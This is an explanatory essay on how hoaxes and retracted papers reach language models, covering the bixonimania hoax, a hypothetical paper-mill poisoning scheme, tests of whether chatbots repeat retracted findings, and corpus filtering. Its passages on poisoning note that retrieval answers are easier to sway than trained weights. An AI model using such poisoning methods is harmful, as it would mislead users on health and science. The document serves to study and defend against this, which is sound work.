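In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Blue light from screens supposedly caused its symptoms, sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. The team described the condition in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Chatbots soon presented it as real.

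The case has features of both poisoning and contamination. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she wanted to show her students how text travels from the web into a model's answers. She therefore meant to influence models, and she chose the claim and where to post it. But she hardly concealed the hoax, which she wanted to look credible only to software and to people who did not read closely. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the university does not exist, and the text includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

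In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through Common Crawl, but the dates make that unlikely for these early answers. The first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024, the first preprint on 26 April and the second on 6 May. For a model to learn the word in training and use it by the end of April, its developer would have had to collect the text, train the model and release it within about six weeks.

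There was also little text for a model to learn from, since at most two blog posts and one preprint were online by the end of April. A model probably would not learn a new disease from so few documents among trillions of tokens, whereas a search engine can find a single page. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots draw on live information from the internet. Retrieval is therefore the most likely source of the early answers, though nobody has published records that would confirm it.

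A third possibility is that a chatbot made up its answer from the question. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how models elaborate on invented details in a user's prompt. Copilot's sentence could have arisen this way, since it contains nothing specific to the blog posts or the preprint. Gemini's answer gives the invented cause, which suggests that it drew on one of those sources, unless the user had already mentioned blue light. The strongest evidence that chatbots used these sources comes from users who described only their symptoms and received the name "bixonimania" in reply, since a chatbot is very unlikely to have invented the same word by chance.

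The timing is much less informative about the source of later answers. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania as probably made up and then, days later, as real. By then a developer could have trained a model on text from after the hoax, so the answer might have come from the weights, a search or both. Switching search off and comparing answers from models with snapshot dates before and after March 2024 would help to separate the two.

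The hoax later led to accidental contamination when other researchers cited the preprints and a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted that paper in March 2026, and the preprint server has taken down both preprints. The *Cureus* authors presumably did not intend to influence a model, but they gave crawlers a peer-reviewed source for the disease. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made language models treat the disease as more credible, though she gives no measurements. News coverage has since produced many pages that describe bixonimania as a hoax, so a newer model may well learn that it is fake, but most fabricated findings never get that much attention.

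### Using a paper mill to influence models

Someone could also use fraudulent papers to poison training data. For instance, a company that sells a food supplement might pay a paper mill for favourable studies in the hope that chatbots would recommend its product. This would be data poisoning because of the company's intent and choice of target, but the papers would look like any others from the mill.

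No case of somebody paying a paper mill to poison AI training data appears to be publicly documented. Osmanovic Thunström warned Scientific American that people might already be using methods like hers for malicious purposes, "in both academia and outside of it", but named no example. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because nobody can tell from a published paper why somebody paid for it. Retraction notices would not settle the matter either, since a journal can establish that authorship was for sale without learning what the buyer wanted. Proof would probably have to come from the buyer's messages or from somebody inside the mill.

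Such a buyer would probably find it easier to influence answers that use retrieval than a model's weights. The early bixonimania answers suggest that a few pages can be enough when a chatbot searches the web and little else exists on the subject. Changing what a model learns in training would take far more text, and the buyer would have to wait for the next model to find out whether it had worked.

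## Testing whether a model repeats retracted findings

One way to test whether a model repeats a retracted finding is to ask it about the finding. The answers are easy to misread, so a useful test has to distinguish three cases. The model may agree with the finding because sound papers also support it, or because it tends to agree with any statement put to it. It may also fail to mention a retraction that it could have reported if asked directly.

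### A test procedure

The tester should choose papers that journals retracted well before the model's snapshot date, ideally a year or more, so that the retraction notice had time to reach the corpus. It is best to leave out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or for an ethical violation, as the Golden Rice trial was. The tester then needs independent evidence of whether each remaining claim is true. Without it, a firm "yes" from the model is overconfident, but nobody can show that it is false.

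The model has to be tested with web search off. The surest way is to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a computer without web access. For a commercial model, the tester can use the developer's API, an interface that lets programs query the model, and leave out any search tool. The tester should also record the exact model version, because ChatGPT, for example, has run on many different models.

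Each paper needs several questions, each asked in a new conversation so that a mention of retraction in one does not influence the next answer. The examples below use "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", a claim that Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues took from a retracted paper for *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025).

| Question | Example | Purpose |
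|---|---|---|
| Claim | Does green coffee extract reduce obesity? | To find out whether the model asserts the finding |
| Reversed claim | Is it true that green coffee extract does not reduce obesity? | To detect a habit of agreeing with any statement |
| Related task | Suggest supplements for weight loss, with reasons. | To find out whether the model uses the finding unprompted |
| Recognition | Which journal published [title], and in what year? | To check that the model can recall the paper at all |
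| Status | From memory, has a journal retracted [title]? | To find out whether the model can report the retraction |

Unless testers also ask whether the model recognizes the paper, they cannot distinguish a model that missed the retraction from one that has no memory of the paper. *What do LLMs know about journal articles* tests models on simple facts of this kind.

The tester should also ask the same questions about unretracted papers from the same journals and years, with similar citation counts. If a model agrees with 65 per cent of the retracted claims and 67 per cent of the matched ones, it barely distinguishes between the two. A set of invented claims in the same style gives a baseline for guessing. If the model agrees with 45 per cent of those, only about 20 points of its agreement with the retracted claims reflect what it learned about the subject.

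Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Repeating each question helps, but only up to a point, because answers about the same claim resemble one another. A standard formula from survey statistics allows for this:

effective number of answers = *nm* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of claims, *m* is the number of repeats, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same claim. With 61 claims, 10 repeats and an assumed *ρ* of 0.5, the 610 answers are worth about 111 independent ones. Thirty repeats would raise that only to 118, whereas doubling the number of claims would double it.

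Finally, the tester should set the scoring rule before reading any answers and have two people apply it separately. The rule has to cover vague replies. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) scored "controversial" as wrong when the correct answer was that a journal had retracted the paper.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a rule for systems that write with references:

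score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim).

If there are no supporting citations, the divisor is 1. A system citing broadly from PubMed would often score 0.998, by the paper's estimate, because retracted papers are rare. The score is therefore informative only on questions likely to lead to a retracted paper. It also counts citations instead of claims, so a model that repeats a retracted finding without citing anything gets a perfect 1.

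### Models, dates and search settings

No published study seems to follow this whole procedure. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, came closest with the 2025 study and with *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026). Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, worked on two other studies. Gu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT about retracted papers on medical imaging, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covered retracted papers on stem cells.

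| Study | Papers | Models | Date | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues | 217, of which 173 retracted | GPT-4o mini (version of 18 July 2024) | Tested September 2024 | Off |
| Thelwall | 161 retracted | GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek R1 70B | Published April 2026 | Off |
| Gu and colleagues | 21 retracted | GPT-4o | Published 2025 | Unclear |
| Yao and colleagues | 93 retracted | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 | Published November 2025 | Not stated, probably on for ChatGPT |

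Thelwall's team queried GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, which did not search the web at the time, and in 2026 Thelwall ran downloaded models offline. Only these two studies clearly test knowledge stored in the models' weights. Yao and colleagues do not say whether web search was on, but ChatGPT gave links to the relevant articles in one set of answers, which suggests that it was searching.

Search can greatly change the result. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on the 21 imaging papers. The tools referenced between 5 and 18 of the papers, whereas ChatGPT had earlier referenced 5.

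None of these studies covers a model from late 2026. The newest model in the table, GPT OSS 120B, came out in August 2025, and Labenbacher and colleagues' test of nine search and chat tools, including ChatGPT 5, ended that September. In the latest check, from October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal got ChatGPT to recommend two retracted papers. They do not name the model version, and two answers are enough to show that the problem still occurs but not how often. The older results are a poor guide to how newer models behave, because a more capable model may recall more retracted findings but also more retraction notices.

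### Agreement with retracted claims

Thelwall and colleagues first asked GPT-4o mini, without mentioning retraction, to grade papers on the four-star scale that British universities use to assess research. They chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, so that the model would have the best chance of having learned about the problems. They submitted each title and abstract 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73 per cent of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

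Late retractions do not explain why the model failed to mention the papers' problems, since the first serious concerns appeared after its training data ends in October 2023 for only eight of the 217 papers. But the ratings are weak evidence about what the model could recall, because a reviewer asked to grade an abstract may not think to report the paper's later history. Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist at HTW Berlin, was not convinced by the method, according to Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted*. She blamed journals and universities for failing to mark withdrawn work properly.

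The team accidentally gave the model two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and it scored them 1.01 and 1.13 stars on average. The model could evidently use a notice in its input, although it never mentioned one from memory.

For the second experiment, the researchers extracted 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. They asked the model ten times whether each claim was true.

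| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True or probably true | 267 | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 58 | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 79 | 13.0% |
| Debated or uncertain | 67 | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 132 | 21.6% |
| False | 7 | 1.1% |

The widely reported figure of two-thirds is the sum of the top three rows. Without "partly true", it falls to 53 per cent. Two people coded the answers, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.598, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If *ρ* is again 0.5, the two-thirds figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way from chance variation alone.

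Some of the claims may be true, but at least one is false. The only fossil of *Acinonyx kurteni* is a forgery, and the paper describing it was retracted in 2012, but more than a decade later GPT-4o mini endorsed the statement that the species is the earliest known cheetah.

The two-thirds figure is much harder to interpret, because the researchers did not include matched claims from sound papers or reversed claims. A model that answered "yes" to most scientific-sounding statements would have produced a similar result. But the model did not support five of the claims in any of its ten answers, so it was not agreeing with everything. All five were about health, and three concerned COVID-19. Such claims are often contradicted in public, and OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful with them.

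A model can fail to mention that a paper was retracted without asserting its false findings. The model had rated all the papers without mentioning a retraction, but it declined to support those five claims when asked about them directly.

### Recognition of retractions

In a 2026 study, Thelwall gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers from the earlier set, all retracted before October 2023, and asked them directly whether each had been retracted. He estimated that the models' training data ends between June and August 2024. That estimate may be too late for DeepSeek R1 70B, a Meta Llama model that DeepSeek trained further, because much of its knowledge probably comes from Llama's older data.

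GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18 per cent), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16 per cent) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12 per cent). All three recognised the same 14, while independent guessing at those rates would have produced an overlap of fewer than one. All three missed 125. The models had therefore learned something about a small group of retractions, probably the ones that people wrote about most.

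Even when the models answered correctly, they usually gave a partly or completely wrong reason for the retraction, and when they named a journal, it was often the wrong one. If scoring also required the right reason, the rates would be well below 12 to 18 per cent.

The wording of the prompt probably lowered the rates. The models were instructed to answer "from its title and abstract", and many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the supplied text. Those models appear to have checked the text for a label instead of recalling what they had learned. Three papers in the comparison set had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models identified them in eight of nine answers when they received the full text. The models missed 82 to 88 per cent of retractions, but this figure is better read as an upper limit on the share they had not learned. Asking about the same papers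 with the words "from memory" would be an easy way to test how much the prompt mattered.

#### False accusations

Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 unretracted papers from eight MDPI journals. Given the full texts, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times, or in 0.11 per cent of usable answers. Given only titles and abstracts, they did so 28 times. The 0.11 per cent rate excludes nearly half of the full-text replies (46,968), which contained no answer or did not follow the required format.

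When the models did make a false accusation, they often invented a detailed retraction notice. One notice described overlapping text and mathematical errors in a paper that had been neither duplicated nor retracted. Thelwall's prompt asked for a copy of the notice "if relevant", which may have encouraged this.

The MDPI papers are also too different from the retracted ones to be a good comparison. Thelwall selected the retracted papers for their online attention, while most of the MDPI papers were ordinary articles. A model that guessed "retracted" whenever a paper sounded notorious would do well on both sets without recalling any retraction notices.

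Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas and his colleagues used a better comparison in 2025, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking, and another 50 were his most cited unretracted papers. The other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt.

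On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5 per cent of those by his namesakes. More than a quarter of their flags on his work were wrong. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on his reputation, an error that a comparison with unrelated papers would not reveal. Some chatbots may have searched the web, so these rates aren't directly comparable with Thelwall's.

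Metze's team gave the list to seven of the chatbots again three months later. This time, some replies described papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. A scorer without a fixed rule could count these replies as identifying a retraction or as failing to.

A model could in principle identify a bad paper from its methods, even if it had never learned of the retraction. Thelwall tested this by asking models whether the MDPI papers contained clear errors. The models reported errors in most of them, and Gemma 3 did so for at least 97 per cent of papers in every journal. Of 30 papers he checked by hand, only two had plausible errors too complex to settle. The models' judgements of quality are therefore of little use for finding papers that deserve retraction.

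### Questions that ask for a study

Gu and colleagues found that ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five of its answers about the 21 imaging papers. It advised caution in three of those answers and gave no warning in the other two. There are too few cases, and the search setting is too unclear, to estimate how often this happens.

The stem-cell study was larger, but its questions make the results hard to compare with Thelwall's. Yao and colleagues turned each retracted paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that…?" The only fully correct answer is the retracted paper, ideally with a warning, so naming it showed that a chatbot could find papers and was not in itself a mistake.

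ChatGPT drew on retracted papers in 74 of 93 answers, and DeepSeek in one. For Grok 3, the study's results table and several passages give 69 answers, but another passage gives 53. That lower figure cannot be right, because the study also reports that ChatGPT and Grok 3 used 59 of the same papers.

The warnings are more relevant to the risk for users. ChatGPT mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 answers, depending on the passage, and Grok 3 in 32. About 27 ChatGPT answers (29 per cent of the questions) and 37 Grok 3 answers (40 per cent) relied on a retracted paper without warning the reader.

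DeepSeek avoided retracted research in all but a single case, mainly because it could not find the papers rather than because of good judgement. Yao and colleagues asked the same kind of question about 20 unretracted articles from the same journals and years. DeepSeek failed to identify any of them and invented references in all 20 answers. It had done the same in 82 of the 93 answers about retracted papers.

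None of the three chatbots called an unretracted article retracted. But twenty articles are too few to rule out a low error rate, since a chatbot that made this mistake 5 per cent of the time would still avoid it in all 20 answers about a third of the time.

The researchers asked each question once and asked a chatbot many questions in a row. They noticed that Grok 3's answers grew more detailed over a session and returned to the earlier pattern after a break. Earlier questions may therefore have influenced later answers, including whether Grok 3 mentioned a retraction.

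### Tracing an answer to one paper

If a model with search off agrees that green coffee extract reduces obesity, it could have learned this from the retracted paper, another trial or an advertisement, or it could have guessed. Thelwall and colleagues made the ratings their main experiment partly because they could not easily check whether any other article reported the same finding as a retracted one.

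No genuine research could support *Acinonyx kurteni* as the earliest cheetah, so a model that produced the name without being given it would almost certainly have learned it from the retracted paper or from text about it. But the researchers included the name in their question, and a model can agree with a statement about a species absent from its training data. A better question would be "What is the earliest known species of cheetah?", because a model can answer *Acinonyx kurteni* only if it has learned the name.

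GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, so it could not have learned from a paper that first appeared in 2024. A tester could compare how often the model agrees with claims from now-retracted papers published before and after the cutoff. If the rates were equal, its agreement with the older claims would probably come from guessing or from other literature. The two sets of claims would have to be similar in subject and plausibility, and any paper first posted as a preprint would have to be dated from that posting.

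It also helps to know that a paper was in the training corpus. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* uses retracted papers from Dolma, along with claims about which the open model OLMo 3 7B answers questions correctly. This shows only that the model could have learned the claims from those papers.

### Training with and without the papers

Comparing two otherwise identical models, as proposed earlier for a single paper, would establish the cause. If *P* is the share of answers that assert a finding, then

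effect of the papers = *P*(trained with them) − *P*(trained without them).

No one appears to have published this experiment for retracted papers. *Rewriting History* made the same kind of comparison for general facts, and *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) made it for a single training example. Researchers usually only estimate the effect of one example because it is difficult to repeat a training run exactly. *Learned, Then Lost* trained pairs of models identically for 199 steps and confirmed that every weight matched. It then changed one example and continued each pair under the same conditions, so any later difference came from that example. It measured differences in the weights and in the models' ability to predict other text, but not whether a model repeated a claim. Much of the effect had faded by the final measurement, which suggests that testing a model soon after it trains on a paper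 would overstate the paper's lasting influence.

Researchers would not need a separate pair of models for every retracted paper. They could divide 200 papers at random into groups A and B, train model 1 with only group A, and train model 2 with only group B. Papers that support the same claim would have to stay together, otherwise a model could learn the claim from the other group. The average effect would then be

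½ × [(A₁ − A₂) + (B₂ − B₁)],

where A₁ is the share of model 1's answers that assert the claims from group A, and so on. Suppose that model 1 asserts 60 per cent of A's claims and 48 per cent of B's, while model 2 asserts 54 and 62 per cent. The effect is ½ × (6 + 14), or 10 percentage points. Model 2 agrees slightly more often overall, but this cancels out because it lowers one difference and raises the other. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show how much of the 10 points is chance.

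The experiment would be expensive for large models, and results from a small one might not apply to them. It would also need a second version that removes both the retracted papers and the news reports, reviews and other passages that repeat their findings. If the models' answers changed only in that version, deleting retracted papers from a corpus would do little to stop a model from repeating their findings.

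## Finding and filtering fraudulent papers before training

Developers can keep a fraudulent paper out of a corpus far more easily than they can remove its claims from a finished model. If a journal has retracted the paper, they mainly need to match their documents to retraction records. If no journal has flagged it, they have to look for signs of fraud in the paper itself, and many sound papers show the same signs.

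### Matching documents to retraction records

Most recent papers have a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers, usually with a nonprofit called Crossref. Biomedical papers usually have a PubMed number as well. A filter can look up these identifiers in three free lists: the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref bought in 2023; the retractions that publishers report directly to Crossref; and the papers that PubMed labels "Retracted Publication". The filter also has to check the type of notice in each entry, because the Retraction Watch database includes corrections and expressions of concern as well as retractions. It also includes 160 papers that journals retracted and later reinstated, according to *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a comparison of retraction records by the company Tesseract Academy.

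Many documents in a training corpus have no identifier, often because software dropped it when converting the page to plain text. The next best way to find retracted papers among them is to match titles and publication years, after lowercasing the titles and removing punctuation and any "RETRACTED:" label. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used title and year to search the scientific part of Dolma for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. He estimates that this part of Dolma contains about 12,200 of them, or about a third. In a sample of those found, 79 per cent had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus.

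An AI model checked 150 matches and found 145 correct. An earlier, smaller check had found only 25 of 30 correct. The estimate is about 0.3 retracted papers per 1,000 scientific documents, well below the two per 1,000 assumed earlier, but it leaves out later retractions and papers with short or common titles.

Errors in the retraction records make matching harder. *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions* (Sebo and Sebo, 2025) compared database records of 35 retracted medical articles with the journals' pages. Retraction Watch had the wrong publication year for seven of them, while PubMed had no errors. In this small sample, a filter that required a paper's year to match Retraction Watch would have missed a fifth of the articles. The filter could accept a different year when the authors and a long title match.

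Title matching can also remove the wrong version of a paper. About 3 per cent of Gracia's matches were to another publication of the same work. For the lung-disease trial, which *JAMA* retracted and republished, this mistake could delete the corrected result.

Preprints need a separate step because each has its own DOI and often a different title. Some preprint servers link to the journal version, and a filter can follow that link. Otherwise, it has to compare authors and abstracts. To find other copies, software can split the retracted paper into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and search the corpus for documents that share many of them. This finds a manuscript in a university archive even if the title has changed, but not a review that restates the finding in new words.

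Searching for the word "retracted" is a poor way to find retracted papers. It misses all the unlabelled copies and catches papers about other kinds of retraction, such as the retraction of tissue during surgery. Deleting every match would also remove the news articles and retraction notices from which a model could learn that a journal withdrew a paper.

### Disagreements between the lists

Databases often disagree about which papers journals have retracted. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) compared 11 sources, including Crossref, PubMed, Retraction Watch and Scopus. Together, these sources listed 85,392 items as retracted. The study compared sources only on the items they covered, so a medical database did not count as disagreeing when it lacked an engineering paper, but agreement was still low. Tesseract Academy reports that in a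 2026 version of the study, with 83,317 items, the sources disagreed about 92.64 per cent of them, and only 41 items counted as retracted in all 11.

These figures make the lists look less reliable than they are, because one source that differs from the rest is enough to count as a disagreement. If six databases each marked 90 per cent of the retracted papers they held, and their omissions were independent, all six would mark only 53 per cent (0.9⁶) of the papers they all held.

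Some disagreements also come from confusing a retracted paper with the notice that retracts it. In *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) checked 201 items by hand and found that 29 per cent were notices. Tesseract Academy found the same confusion in OpenAlex, which marks 94.5 per cent of retraction notices as retracted papers. A filter that relied on OpenAlex would delete most of the notices along with the papers.

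Tesseract Academy compared Retraction Watch's list of retracted papers with the retractions that publishers report to Crossref. It found 58,449 papers in both, 1,798 only in Retraction Watch's list and 20,458 only in Crossref's. A filter that used only Retraction Watch's list would therefore miss about a quarter of the combined total.

A corpus builder should combine the lists. *The indexation of retracted literature in seven principal scholarly databases* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2024) recommends the same for research on retractions. Markowitz combined three sources for papers published since 2013. He took 23,647 papers from Retraction Watch, 6,045 from PubMed and 20,044 through Crossref, and had 43,261 after removing duplicates. Crossref's contribution may look larger than it was, because he kept only the Retraction Watch entries with a PubMed number.

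Several technical details can make a combined list incomplete:

- In about a quarter of Crossref's retraction entries, the notice has the same DOI as the paper. A builder who removes every notice's DOI from the list would therefore let those retracted papers back into the corpus.
- Some entries contain misspellings. Crossref records one paper's status as "retration", although its title begins with "RETRACTED".
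- PubMed's interface for programs returns at most 10,000 items per search. McCumber (2025), in *An attempt to identify 199 PubMed items*, describes how the 11-source study lost 199 papers this way. Searching one year at a time avoids the problem.

### Signs of fraud in unflagged papers

Even a perfect list of retractions omits fraudulent papers that journals retract after the snapshot date or never retract. Investigators have several ways to find these papers, most of which they developed for journals rather than training corpora.

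Some authors hide copied text from plagiarism checks by running it through software that replaces words with synonyms. The software also replaces technical terms, turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", for example. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches 130 million articles every week for known phrases of this kind and other signs of misconduct, according to Retraction Watch. It has flagged 78 papers in one Springer Nature journal. Searching for phrases takes little computing power and works on plain text, but it finds only phrases that somebody has already noticed, and paper mills that write with modern chatbots don't need the software that produces them.

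Paper mills reuse pictures of cells or protein tests, sometimes after rotating or cropping them. Software can compare figures across papers and find matches that a reader would miss. A text corpus contains no figures, so its builder would have to obtain the original files. This method misses newly generated images and papers without images, and a match doesn't prove fraud, because an honest author can insert the wrong picture by mistake.

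The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible given the sample size. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. The test is useful only for small samples, because with 100 or more people every average to two decimal places is possible. A forger can also pass it by inventing a complete data set and calculating the averages from that. In genetics, software can check whether the short DNA sequences listed in a paper match the genes that the authors name. Wrong sequences are common in suspected paper-mill work, but they also occur in genuine research.

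**Citations and authors.** Paper mills often cite their own products and group authors who have never worked together. A network of citations and co-authors can reveal these clusters, as it did with the Pharmakon papers. The corpus text often lacks the necessary references. Gracia found reference lists in only 3 of 3,001 papers he checked in Dolma's scientific part, so a builder would need to get them from a catalogue such as OpenAlex. With the references, software can also check that the cited works exist. One analysis, reported by Retraction Watch, found fabricated references in one in 277 papers that PubMed indexed in 2026. An invented reference suggests careless use of a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of invented data than a duplicated image is.

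### Classifiers trained on retracted papers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to tell two groups of papers apart, so nobody has to specify the differences in advance. The cancer classifier by Scancar and colleagues gives each sentence of a title and abstract a probability of coming from a paper mill, then averages these probabilities. On papers outside its training set, it caught 87 per cent of retracted paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of presumably genuine ones. In another test, on papers that experts had identified from their images, it caught the same share and wrongly flagged only 0.9 per cent of the genuine papers. Because the classifier used only text, this result is good evidence that mills reuse templates.

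These results probably overstate how well classifiers work on ordinary papers, since many of the genuine papers came from elite journals. Classifiers do much worse when the sound papers come from the same journals as the bad ones. In *Predicting retracted research*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) assembled 9,028 papers published between 2000 and 2020, half of them retracted and half unretracted papers from the same journals and years. Their best model, a small version of Meta's Llama, classified 68.2 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two commercial chatbots answered that none of the papers had been retracted.

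Fletcher and Stevenson also removed one type of information at a time to find out what their simpler classifiers relied on. Removing the publication year reduced accuracy most and removing the abstract reduced it least, but the best and worst results differed by less than two percentage points. The classifiers seem to have relied on weak associations with date, topic and country rather than flaws in the research. They were also predicting retraction for any reason, so even a perfect score would not have shown that they could separate fraud from other causes of retraction.

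Markowitz (2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 others from the same journals and years, nearly all on the same topics. He expected fraudulent authors to write more obscurely, and he combined five measures, including jargon, abstract wording and readability, into one obscurity score. The fraudulent papers scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random fraudulent paper would outscore a random sound one about 58 per cent of the time. But the readability measure rated the fraudulent papers easier to read, contrary to his prediction.

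The five measures classified 60.7 per cent of the papers correctly. A model that used thousands of words and two-word phrases reached 75.6 per cent. Markowitz concludes that such methods are probably ineffective for detecting new cases of fraud.

A developer also can't rely on asking a language model whether a paper is sound. The open models that Thelwall tested on MDPI papers flagged "clear errors" in 58 to nearly 100 per cent of them, depending on the model and journal, so a filter based on such answers would delete most of the literature. Stronger models may be better at telling sound papers from flawed ones, but a developer would first have to measure how often they flag sound papers. Even an excellent reviewer could miss a fabricated study if the experiment it describes has no flaws.

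### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can catch most fraudulent papers and still be wrong about most of the papers it flags, because sound papers far outnumber fraudulent ones. If 2 per cent of a million papers are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones will flag 18,000 fraudulent papers and 49,000 sound ones.

| | Papers | Flagged | Not flagged |
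|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Sound | 980,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 67,000 | 933,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged papers, or 27 per cent, are fraudulent. In general,

share of flags that are correct = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the fraction of papers that are fraudulent (the base rate), *s* is the fraction of fraudulent papers that the detector catches, and *f* is the fraction of sound papers that it wrongly flags.

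This problem does not appear in studies with equal numbers of good and bad papers, because *b* is then 50 per cent. In such a study, 95 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. The next table shows the formula's results for the published classifiers.

| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct flags at *b* = 50% | At 10% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 95% | 67% | 27% |
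| Scancar and colleagues, retracted papers | 87% | 4.4% | 95% | 69% | 29% |
| Scancar and colleagues, experts' lists | 87% | 0.9% | 99% | 92% | 67% |
| Markowitz, best model | 77% | 26% | 75% | 25% | 6% |
| Fletcher and Stevenson, best model | 69% | 33% | 68% | 19% | 4% |

In the two rows for Scancar and colleagues, the classifier catches the same share of bad papers. But if 2 per cent of papers are bad, a flagged paper is more than twice as likely to be bad when the classifier wrongly flags 0.9 per cent of sound papers instead of 4.4 per cent. A developer choosing between detectors should therefore first check how often each one flags sound papers.

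Matching can also make a detector look less useful than it would be in practice. Some journals have published thousands of paper-mill articles, and a real filter can use that information. A classifier can't benefit from it in a test where every fraudulent paper is matched with a sound one from the same journal and year. If 30 per cent of the papers on some topic are fraudulent, 89 per cent of the example detector's flags would be correct, so it makes sense to concentrate on journals and subjects with a known problem.

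Combining different signs of fraud also helps. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 67,000 flagged papers, it would flag 16,200 fraudulent ones and 2,450 sound ones, so 87 per cent of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. A second detector would add little if both reacted to awkward English, because they would wrongly flag many of the same papers.

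People could check the flagged papers instead, as they do at three journals that are testing Scancar and colleagues' classifier on new manuscripts. At half an hour per paper, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to check 67,000 papers. Journals can divide the checks among many editors, but a corpus builder could probably check only the most influential papers.

### Deleting, down-weighting or labelling

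Deleting a retracted paper is usually the best choice. Gracia estimates that Dolma's scientific part contains about 12,200 of them, a tiny share of its documents, so a model would lose little general knowledge without them. Among the papers he matched, the retraction records list plagiarism as a reason for 11 per cent and duplicate publication for 10 per cent. Deleting these loses even less, because the original or another copy of the text often remains in the corpus. A developer can use the reasons for retraction to make exceptions for papers such as the Golden Rice trial, although some notices are too vague for this.

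The developer should keep the retraction notice, because a model that has never encountered it cannot warn a user who asks about the paper. But a notice often names the paper without repeating its finding, so a model may not connect the retraction to the finding. A short replacement text could link them. For the lung-disease trial, it could mention the swapped labels and give the corrected result. Tian and Rizoiu's models corrected their direct answers after training on true statements, but nobody appears to have tested this approach on retracted papers.

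Keeping the whole paper with a warning label is riskier, because Slocum and colleagues found that models absorbed plausible falsehoods despite explicit warnings. Labels work much better in a prompt. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as original or corrected, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. So a label is worth storing for retrieval, even if the developer removes the paper from the training text.

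A developer can also give a paper less weight, either by including it in training less often or by multiplying its penalty by a number *w* below 1. If a share *q* of the passages on a question support a false answer, and all of those have the lower weight, a model that matches the weighted frequencies gives that answer a probability of

*wq* ÷ (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.1, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.47. But if no other text disputes the claim, *q* is 1 and the probability stays at 1 for any weight above zero. Lower weight can then help only by making the claim too rare for the model to learn. Down-weighting is therefore least dependable for obscure findings from paper mills, because other researchers seldom check them.

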